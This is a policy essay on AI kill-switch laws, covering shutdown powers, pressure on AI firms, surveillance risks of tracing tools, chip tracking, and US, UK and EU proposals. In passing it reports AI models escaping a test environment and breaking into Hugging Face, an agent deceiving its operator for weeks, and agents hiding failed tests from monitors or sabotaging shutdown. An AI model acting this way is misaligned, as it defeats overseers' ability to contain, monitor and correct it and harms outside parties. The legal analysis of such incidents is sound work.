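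Most governments also have no leading AI developer to give orders to, but they can still press a foreign company to withdraw. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority was concerned about privacy, and OpenAI restored the service after making changes. The case doesn't show that the regulator acted for a bad reason, but it does show that a regulator can cause a whole country to lose access to an AI service.

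Governments that want to control information may prefer changing a model's answers to shutting it down. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered some content from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, blocked after it produced insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The rest of the service stayed available. Selective controls attract less attention than a blackout, and the same ability to disable one capability could block instructions for making a nerve agent or answers about a massacre.

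### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 already gives the US president broad emergency power over communications. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the president may close "any facility or station for wire communication" or let a government department take it over. Congress added this power over wires in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. A separate power over radio applies in any national emergency. The government must compensate the owners, but the president doesn't need a court's approval first.

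The power over wires lasts until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress stops it sooner. No president has used section 706 to shut down the internet. In 2010, when critics said a Senate cybersecurity bill would create an "internet kill switch", its supporters replied that section 706 already gave the president broader authority. After Egypt's blackout, the sponsors added a clause denying the president any power to shut down the internet, but the bill never passed. In 2020, Senator Rand Paul, who blocked Kennedy's AI bill in 2026, sponsored legislation to take the section 706 powers away.

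It is unclear whether section 706 covers AI. Running a model is hard to describe as wire communication, but the cables into a data center easily qualify, so a president could try to isolate a hosted model by closing its connections. No court has ruled on this. The section's history is somewhat reassuring, since presidents have had the power through several wars without using it on the internet. But the power has also long outlasted the emergency that produced it, and it may now apply to technology its drafters never imagined.

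### Threats without an order

Officials may not need to order a shutdown if the threat of one is enough to make a company do what they want. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $50 million a day, and the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance of one lasting ten days. The expected loss is $100 million, so the developer would expect to save money by granting any favor that cost less, even if it was confident a court would eventually find the order illegal.

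The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic is the clearest public example of a threat against an AI company, though it concerned contracts and compelled supply, not a shutdown. It failed, since Anthropic refused and sued. Successful threats are less likely to become known, because a company that has given in has little reason to complain, so it is impossible to tell from public cases how common successful threats are.

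Punishing one company can also influence its competitors. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or be labeled a threat. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Informal pressure can be useful. If a regulator calls a developer about a dangerous fault and the developer fixes it that afternoon, customers avoid an outage. US law tries to separate persuasion from coercion. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a New York regulator could criticize the National Rifle Association but could not coerce insurers into dropping it to suppress its views. This distinction may be hard to apply to AI. A demand to repair a model's safeguards is clearly connected to a shutdown threat, while a demand to stop criticizing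 the government is not, and many demands, such as a request for early access to new models, fall somewhere in between.

### Dependence on another country's switch

A country can also use its companies' services to pressure other governments. In March 2025, while pushing Ukraine to accept peace talks, the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images that the US government buys from the American company Maxar. It restored access within days, after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire. The United States had been paying for these images, so it was partly withdrawing its own aid, but this made little difference to Ukrainian officers planning the next day's operations.

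In a less clear case that year, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court. The report still alarmed many European officials whose offices ran on American software.

Outsiders also sometimes cut off internet access for whole populations. Rosson and Anthonio counted 18 cross-border internet shutdowns in 2025, affecting seven countries and territories, including Ukraine and Palestine. Many of these places were already suffering conflict or occupation, so these shutdowns are a poor guide to how allies would treat each other.

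In Britain, some peers want ministers to be able to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centers. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the idea but argued that Britain's reliance on foreign technology already gives other countries a kill switch over its infrastructure. It also cites a survey by the Swiss technology company Proton in which 74 percent of respondents worried about losing access to services. Both companies sell alternatives to American products, so they benefit from this worry, but the June 2026 order made it much more credible.

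Export controls were enough to apply this kind of pressure in June, but a kill-switch law could make it easier. In June, Americans lost access along with foreigners, and their complaints gave the government a reason to settle. If the law required developers to be able to cut off chosen groups of users, a future order could leave Americans unaffected. That precision would reduce accidental harm at home but make it politically easier to use the controls against foreigners.

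### Attackers and insiders

Anyone who breaks into a system's shutdown controls can use them. A group of lawyers and technologists used this argument against Lieu's bill in the Washington Examiner article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They also argued that a mandated switch would not solve the problem of rogue AI and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They recommended rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

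Hackers could abuse a shutdown control much as they abused the management network of a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they entered the network and used its ordinary management commands to overwrite the memory of tens of thousands of customers' modems. Ukrainians lost their connections, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The hackers did not have to attack each modem separately because the network gave them access to all of them.

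Employees already have access that hackers must steal. In 2017, a Twitter contractor deactivated Trump's account on his last day of work, and it stayed offline for 11 minutes. In a more serious case in Texas in 2010, a former employee of a car dealer used a colleague's password to disable more than 100 customers' cars. The dealer had fitted the cars with devices that could stop them from starting if the owners missed payments, but some of the owners whose cars were disabled had paid on time.

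Supporters of a mandate can reply that AI companies can already turn off their own systems. Lieu's bill would leave the controls with the company, so it would not add a government-run switch that hackers could target. An attacker who has taken over a developer's servers could stop its models whether or not the law required a switch. This reply is fairly convincing for a company that already has fast, central controls.

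That argument is less convincing for a company that doesn't. Stopping a large hosted model may now take many steps at several companies. A law might lead the company to replace these steps with a single command, which would work better in an emergency but would also be more useful to someone who stole access to it. Requiring two employees to approve the command would reduce this risk but add some delay.

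An attacker could also forge a shutdown order without touching the controls. In 2021 hackers used police officers' stolen email accounts to send fake emergency requests for customer data, and Bloomberg later reported that Apple and Meta had complied with some of them. The companies were trying to respond quickly because such requests usually involve a threat to someone's life. A shutdown order with a 90-minute deadline would put similar pressure on a company's staff, so they would need a reliable way to confirm with the issuing agency that the order was real.

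### Free-speech objections

Officials could shut down a model to punish its maker for criticizing them. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. The American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation all filed briefs supporting Anthropic, so the concern isn't confined to one side of politics. That motive is hard to prove, however. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion.

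A broader objection is that a shutdown suppresses the model's output, which may itself be speech, or deprives users of information they have a right to receive. US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. Even if the answers are not protected, users could argue that they need the tool to write and research.

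Two Supreme Court decisions suggest how judges might approach orders to shut down AI systems. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the court struck down an order that had closed a newspaper for publishing scandalous attacks on officials. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it allowed New York to close an adult bookstore because prostitution was taking place there, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. Stopping an agent that is hacking into hospitals looks more like *Arcara*, while stopping a chatbot because it produces embarrassing answers about a president looks more like *Near*.

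Many AI emergencies would be harder to classify, because the harmful conduct may consist entirely of text, such as instructions for making a pathogen or code that breaks into a bank. The government could cite the TikTok case, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that threatened an enormous platform for speech, because Congress had passed it to address China's access to users' data. But the Court had a specific law and a public debate to examine. Judges would have much less to examine if an official shut down a model overnight and kept the reasons secret.

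A shutdown mandate that banned publishing model weights might also restrict protected speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code can be protected speech, partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are numbers that people can't read the way they read code, so the precedent may not cover them. If it does, such a ban would be harder to defend than a requirement that a company be able to stop its own servers.

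## How could tools that trace AI use become instruments of surveillance?

Records that help a company stop one dangerous user also show what its other users are doing. They become surveillance tools if officials can search them for people they dislike, or obtain them without going to a judge. Lieu's House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, does little to prevent this, although some technology that would protect users already exists.

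Companies need some records of how their models are used. A provider that can't tell which requests come from a dangerous agent may have to stop the model for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality. The best argument for tracing tools is that they can make shutdowns narrower.

### Logs, identifiers and identity checks

| Tool | What it records | Who can usually read it |
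|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Account, time, network address, prompts, answers, and the tools an agent used | The model's provider and the business running the agent, each for its own part |
| Agent identifiers | Which agent acted, and sometimes its user and developer | Websites and other agents it deals with, and whoever keeps the registry |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Name, contact and payment details, and sometimes the customer's owners | The cloud company and, under some proposals, the US Commerce Department |
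| Chip location checks | A chip's rough location, and sometimes its condition | The chip's owner, its manufacturer and export-control officials |

The furniture maker's purchasing agent leaves logs in at least two places. The model's provider has the text of each request and answer, while the furniture maker has a record of what the agent did in the company's accounts. An investigator may need both to connect an instruction with a payment. Orders for screws reveal little that is private, but people also tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, so a provider's logs can reveal more than a search history.

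Logs usually identify an account, but one account may run hundreds of agents. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and his co-authors have proposed ways to tell these agents apart. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), they suggest giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. They think identifiers are most justified for systems that could have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds an "agent card" with further information about the agent, and proposes allowing only certain parties to see an identifier.

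*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that if an agent splits a harmful job among sub-agents, an identifier could also link their activities to the original agent, so that an operator could stop the whole group and nothing else. The paper also warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

How much an identifier reveals depends on where it works. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organization's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The furniture maker's agent might have the local identifier 4,182 in its provider's records, a number that means nothing to outsiders. An agent with a global identifier could show the same one to a clinic, a lawyer and a newspaper's tip line. Anyone who combined the three sites' records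 could learn a great deal about the user without knowing their name.

Investigators could find the person responsible for an agent through a registry, a database that matches agents' identifiers to people. If each provider kept its own registry, investigators would have to ask about one agent at a time, but a central government registry would let officials look up everyone in it.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who rent their computers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explains that the companies would also have had to report these customers, and certain AI training by them, to the department. The proposal was still not final in March 2025, according to the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. A January 2026 bill in the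 US House of Representatives, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would require similar checks.

Both proposals concern only foreigners, but a cloud company can't know which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information. Many smaller firms would also have to do this work. Most members of i2Coalition, the trade group that responded to the Commerce proposal in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), are small or medium-sized.

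A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is better targeted. It aims to stop companies from getting around chip export restrictions by renting computers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide significant computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country.

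The threshold for significant computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data center operator therefore has good reason to investigate who owns its biggest customers, but much less reason to investigate a student renting one chip. High thresholds like this protect privacy by keeping most people out of the records.

### The user-suspension clause in H.R. 9917

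Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require a company to be able to suspend any "account, user, or use pattern" that it or the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk. That risk can be of a covered incident, such as an AI sabotaging its own shutdown, or of "a violation of law or the terms of service". Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to AI that can cause catastrophic harm, but the wording would also cover petty offenses and breaches of a private contract. The bill doesn't define "use pattern" or specify how likely the violation must be.

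There are good reasons to want a clause like this. Intelligence agencies may know that certain accounts belong to a foreign hacking group when the provider doesn't. Identifying a pattern of use also helps against attackers who open a new account whenever they lose one.

The clause also requires only the ability to suspend users. The Secretary's power to order a suspension comes from a separate provision and applies only after the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, so a breach of the terms of service alone would not justify an order. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

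Officials might still abuse the clause. Suppose an activist group uses an agent to collect public posts about immigration raids and map them. The Department of Homeland Security, which would enforce the bill, also carries out the raids. An official decides that the map might help people commit the crime of obstructing officers, and notices that the provider's terms forbid gathering information about individuals without their consent. The Secretary identifies requests to map immigration officers as a risky use pattern.

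Without a covered incident, the Secretary can't order the company to act. But the department could send the company a description of the pattern. The company could refuse to act on it, but the same department would write the company's rules and could fine it for other violations. Most providers' terms let them suspend users for a wide range of reasons, so the company might suspend the activists to avoid a dispute with the department.

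A covered incident might not be hard to find either. The definition includes an AI concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, and neither has to cause any damage. A coding agent that hid a failed test from its monitor might qualify. Suspending the activists in response would be hard to defend as proportionate, since they had nothing to do with the coding agent. But only the company can use the bill's appeal process. If it didn't appeal, the activists would have to sue, probably under the First Amendment.

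In court, the activists would have a better chance of challenging a formal order than of challenging quiet pressure. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such material. The activists could face the same problem if an AI company cited its terms of service.

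Suspending a pattern also requires finding everyone who fits it. The company would have to search its users' requests, and would end up with a list of people interested in immigration raids. The bill doesn't require the company to hand over the list, but it lets the Secretary subpoena documents without a judge's prior approval. In 2017, Customs and Border Protection, part of the same department, used a power meant for customs records to demand the identity behind an anonymous Twitter account that criticized President Trump's immigration policy. The agency withdrew its demand the day after Twitter sued, so the user was protected mainly by Twitter's willingness to go to court.

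A journalist could be in a weaker position than the activists. A reporter who tests whether a chatbot will help a stalker has to break the provider's terms on purpose, so an official could easily find a violation. Suspending the reporter's account might end the investigation, and the logs could expose sources whose messages the reporter had asked the model to summarize.

### Telemetry and secrecy

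After an emergency order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, which investigators need to find out what went wrong. But the bill doesn't define telemetry, limit the duty to the accounts involved, or set a date when the company may delete the data. On a broad reading, an order about one user could stop a company from deleting anyone's logs. The Secretary must also verify that the company obeyed, and the bill lists telemetry and on-site inspection among the ways to do so. Officials could therefore see some of these records without a subpoena.

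The bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from federal, state, local and tribal public-records laws. This makes sense for details of an unrepaired security flaw, which would help attackers, but it would also make it hard for a reporter to learn from those submissions how often the department asks companies to suspend people. The exemption doesn't clearly cover the Secretary's own orders, though officials might find other grounds to withhold them.

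Two provisions work against secrecy. A company under an order must notify affected users as far as practicable, and the Secretary must tell Congress what was ordered and why. But the report to Congress need not be public or include the number of suspended users, and neither provision applies to an informal request.

A small amendment would remove much of the danger. If the Secretary could identify users only when there is a risk of a covered incident, companies would still have to act against catastrophic misuse, but they and the police would deal with ordinary offenses as they do now. Lawmakers could also limit the duty to preserve records to those connected with the incident.

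### The dispute over tracking chips

Chip location checks are a smaller threat to individuals, because a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. They matter more to foreign companies and governments, which worry that if a chip can report its location to the United States, the United States might also be able to shut it down remotely.

The usual proposal for locating a chip is to time a signal sent to it and back. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored inside and returns it. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key. TechSpot cites a former engineer, Tim Fist, who expects this method to show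 which country a chip is in.

A location check can detect a smuggled chip but can't disable it. Illinois congressman Bill Foster, a former chip designer, originally wanted to do both, and told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting. Remote disabling already works on some other machines. After Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, in 2022, the dealer tracked the machines to Chechnya by satellite and locked them remotely. People who sympathize with the dealer may still dislike that a seller can switch off something they have paid for.

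China's internet regulator raised this fear in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American experts who had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had either capability. In a post a few days later, it argued that a kill switch built into a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit, unlike optional software that the owner controls.

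That objection is strong against a disabling switch, because whoever stole the keys might be able to stop hospitals and banks around the world. It is much weaker against a location check, which can work without any power to stop the chip. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose both. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the company's underlying worry as a loss of trust among overseas customers.

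The Chip Security Act, the main US proposal, is milder than Foster's original idea. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that a draft prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process, and left telemetry and slowing chips for a later study. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of detecting whether exported chips have gone to forbidden places. Signals are one option, but the department could choose inspections instead. Rehman objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the date could move the evidence beforehand.

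The two sides also disagree about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100 chips.

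Nvidia itself has since adopted a form of tracking. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company announced on November 30 that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where each chip is. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, and government audits use its records. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate. It is harder to track a chip that a smuggler has disconnected from the internet, though a chip that stops responding would at least arouse suspicion.

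The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. The committee vote was 42–0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill on December 8, and that it contains new duties for businesses to track their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, lists the Chip Security Act as part of the defense bill. The House could vote within days.

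### Retention limits and warrants

The simplest way for a company to protect users is to delete their records, since it can't hand over what it no longer has. Many AI companies already delete some logs after a fixed period, often 30 days. But a court can override such a policy. In May 2025, a judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to erase. The order covered new conversations until late September. An emergency order under H.R. 9917 could have a similar effect.

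Early deletion also makes it harder to investigate slow attacks. In the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, an agent deceives its operator for weeks, and the first signs might be deleted before anyone looks. A company could reduce this problem by deleting the text of conversations after a month but keeping a record of which credential used which tool, and when, for a year.

Requiring a warrant is a workable safeguard for records that companies do keep. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's phone location history from a phone company. The ruling doesn't settle how much protection chatbot logs have, but Forbes reported in 2025 that Homeland Security agents had obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data in a child-exploitation case. That case suggests that a warrant requirement need not prevent ordinary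 police work, and a law could make an exception for emergencies.

A warrant protects people less when it names a pattern of use instead of a particular person. Police used to serve Google with warrants for data on every phone near a crime scene, including about 11,500 in 2020. In 2023 Google announced that it would move location histories onto users' own phones, so it could no longer search them for everyone in an area. Changing who held the data did more to end these searches than having judges review each request.

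### Logs that operators hold and credentials that hide names

AI companies could make a similar change for agents. The business that runs an agent would keep the detailed logs, and the model's provider would keep only enough to suspend an account. A guilty business could rewrite its logs. To make this detectable, the software can compute a short fingerprint of each entry that also depends on the entry before it, and send the fingerprints to an outsider. The outsider can't read the log, but if the business later changes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match.

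Web browsers have relied for years on public logs with a related design to catch fraudulent website certificates, so the mathematics is well tested. But it proves only that nobody changed an entry after writing it. If an agent gave its operator false information from the start, the log would be consistent but false.

Credentials can also prove one fact about a user without revealing the rest. Germany's electronic identity card, in use since 2010, can confirm that its holder is over 18 without giving a name or date of birth. It can also generate a pseudonym that stays the same at one website but differs at every other. An AI provider using this system could ban a pseudonym and recognize the same person if they tried again, but nobody could track that person from site to site. A banned person could still get around this with a replacement card, which produces a new pseudonym, or by borrowing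 someone else's card.

Privacy Pass, an internet standard since 2024, reveals even less. A trusted service checks a user or device once and issues tokens that a website can verify but can't trace back to that check. Apple has built a version into its phones since 2022, mostly so that people don't have to prove they aren't robots. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare proposed related credentials that would let websites limit how heavily AI agents use them without identifying the agents' users. Privacy Pass tokens have worked at a large scale for people visiting websites, but stopping a capable agent that is trying to collect new credentials would be much harder.

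The police can't use any of these credentials to identify who committed a crime. Some designs would let a judge and the issuer of a credential jointly reveal its owner. That would help identify someone extorting hospitals, but a journalist would be protected only as long as both the judge and the issuer were willing to refuse.

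## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and under what checks?

A senior official should probably be able to order a shutdown without first going to court, but only if the company won't act, and only for about a week unless a judge extends the order. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House, would give officials more freedom by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown with no end date after any "covered incident".

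In June 2026 the US government used an export-control letter to stop two Anthropic models because it had no law written for the purpose. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Lawmakers have since proposed several shutdown powers, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

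In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones each proposed a shutdown power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government proposed a different power over technology suppliers. In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Of the powers in the table, only the European Commission's is already law. A dash means that public outlines of a measure do not specify the point.

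| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Evidence needed | In force during appeal? | When it ends | Who verifies | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | No stated standard | Yes, unless a court suspends it | No end date | The Secretary | Users, operators and Congress |
| California's proposal | State officials | An emergency in which a company refuses to act | — | — | — | Independent auditors check the shutdown protocol | — |
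| Sobel's clause | UK Secretary of State | A catastrophic risk linked to AI | Reasonable grounds | Not stated | After a review, with no fixed date | Not stated | Parliament, within seven days |
| Clement-Jones's clause | UK government | A threat to national security | — | — | — | — | — |
| UK supplier directions | UK Secretary of State | A national security risk from a supplier | The minister considers the order necessary and proportionate | — | — | — | The organization receiving the order; the supplier may not be told |
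| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission finds a restriction "necessary and appropriate" | No separate standard for a withdrawal | Yes, unless a court suspends it | No fixed date | The Commission | The model's provider |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | A developer wants to release an advanced model | — | — | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | A dangerous model | — | — | — | Government evaluators inside companies | — |

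### After an order under H.R. 9917

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary must consult two other senior officials and determine that a covered incident has occurred before ordering a developer to stop a model. The bill doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. The incident must already have happened, so the Secretary can't act on a warning alone, even a credible one.

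The developer has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the developer asks right at the deadline, the Secretary has until noon the following Monday to answer. A request that goes unanswered counts as refused, so the Secretary can't delay an appeal by never answering. But the developer may then get no reasons, which would leave judges with less to examine.

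The developer can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but the court has no deadline for ruling. The bill doesn't require the developer to wait for the Secretary's answer, so its lawyers could file on Monday afternoon and ask the judges to suspend the order. Judges usually grant such a request only if the company is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and they tend to defer to officials on national security. Without a suspension, the developer could wait months for a ruling, as the same court took almost seven months to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

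The 48-hour and five-day deadlines also appear in US aviation law. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds an airline with an emergency order, the airline has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency, and it must get an answer within five days. That answer comes from a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which must also decide the whole appeal within 60 days. The deadlines in H.R. 9917 may come from aviation law, but the bill omits the outside reviewer. Instead, the official who issued the order reconsiders it, and the 60-day limit applies only to the company.

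The missing end date is a bigger problem than any of these deadlines. The Secretary must verify that the developer obeyed, but nobody has to check whether the danger has passed. If the developer fixed the fault in a week, the 48-hour window for a petition would already have closed. The bill gives it no other formal way to ask the Secretary to lift the order, so it would have to rely on goodwill or sue.

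A developer might also consider disobeying, because paying the fine could cost less than obeying. The maximum penalty is $20 million a day, while a company earning $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day. The Secretary would also have to hold a hearing before imposing the fine. But the attorney general could ask a federal court to enforce the order sooner, and few companies would defy a judge. Colgan and colleagues similarly conclude that if private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to cut a data center's power is through the courts. They criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

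### Was the Hugging Face intrusion a "covered incident"?

Lieu introduced H.R. 9917 about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The bill may not cover a case like this.

The bill's covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown, large-scale unintended harm, concealment from monitoring, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

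OpenAI could argue that the intrusion happened during structured testing, because it happened during an evaluation. The evaluation did not meet the bill's definition of red-teaming, which is testing "in a controlled environment", because the models had escaped the environment. But OpenAI would still have a good argument, because the bill treats red-teaming as one kind of structured testing, with a controlled environment as one of its special requirements. "Other structured testing" must then include tests that lack at least one of those requirements, and an evaluation in an environment that fails to contain the models could be one of them.

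The government could argue that the testing ended once the activity left the test environment. OpenAI may have structured what happened on its own machines, but not the break-in at another company, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Courts often read a general phrase such as "other structured testing" in light of the specific example before it, and the example here requires control. The exemption also sensibly protects developers who deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, since they would test less if every time they succeeded it counted as an emergency, but that purpose doesn't extend to this case.

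The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but OpenAI's fits the wording at least as well. Even if the exemption didn't apply, the government would have to show that the intrusion was one of the four kinds of incident. If the models broke in to complete their assigned task, OpenAI could say that they were pursuing the goal it intended by a method it didn't intend. The government could answer that loss of control includes an AI altering safety restrictions without permission. The government would have an easier argument if the models had hidden their actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

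This ambiguity could affect many cases. California's governor refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A broad exemption for testing could therefore exclude the kind of incident that did most to create support for a kill switch. Congress could fix this by exempting only conduct confined to systems whose owners had agreed to the test. California's executive order addressed the problem more directly and called for a definition of reportable incidents that covered the recent cases.

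A shutdown order may also be the wrong remedy for such an incident. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that the real lesson of the Hugging Face breach is how self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. A better-sealed test environment would have prevented the intrusion, while an order under H.R. 9917 could only have come afterward. California is trying another remedy. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The prospect of damages could lead companies to contain their tests better without anyone having to stop a model.

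### The British amendments

ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, worked with Alex Sobel on his clause, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored the clause, including Conservatives and a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. Its text, in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to shut down a data center or an AI system running in one.

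The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer systems, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. The catastrophe could be large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. This test is a better safeguard than H.R. 9917's "determines", which has no stated reasonableness requirement, because a court can check whether the grounds were reasonable. It also lets the government act before a catastrophe happens, since the risk of one is enough.

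Sobel's clause has other good features. Within seven days of an order, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament the reasons for it and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centers would have to hold regular emergency exercises and keep secure channels for receiving orders, which would make a forged order easier to spot.

However, its appeal rules might leave an operator that obeys a shutdown order with weaker rights than one that defies it. If officials suspected an operator of breaking the regulations, they could close its premises or turn off its systems, and the operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures and award compensation. The clause doesn't clearly offer the same remedy to an operator that obeyed the original order. That operator could ask for ordinary judicial review, but English courts seldom award damages in such cases.

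The Commons had not considered the clause by June 3. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a June 16 debate on new clauses, but Sobel's clause evidently did not make it into the bill, because Clement-Jones later asked the Lords for a similar power. According to ITPro, he called the power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. The Lords examined the bill in a Grand Committee, which holds no votes, so an amendment can't pass there if the government objects.

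Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), quoting the BBC, reports that the UK government objected to a kill switch because blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere. A British switch could still protect people from AI used in Britain.

The government seems to accept this point in another part of the same bill. In August the cybersecurity minister, Liz Lloyd, proposed letting ministers order organizations that provide essential services to stop using a particular supplier's products, or to disable those they already have. Under UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), the minister must believe that the supplier's goods or services could create a risk to national security, and that the order is necessary and proportionate. The power covers services from abroad. A hosted AI model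 is presumably a service, so a minister could use the power to make hospitals or power companies stop using one. The model would keep running, but the order could feel much like a shutdown to those customers.

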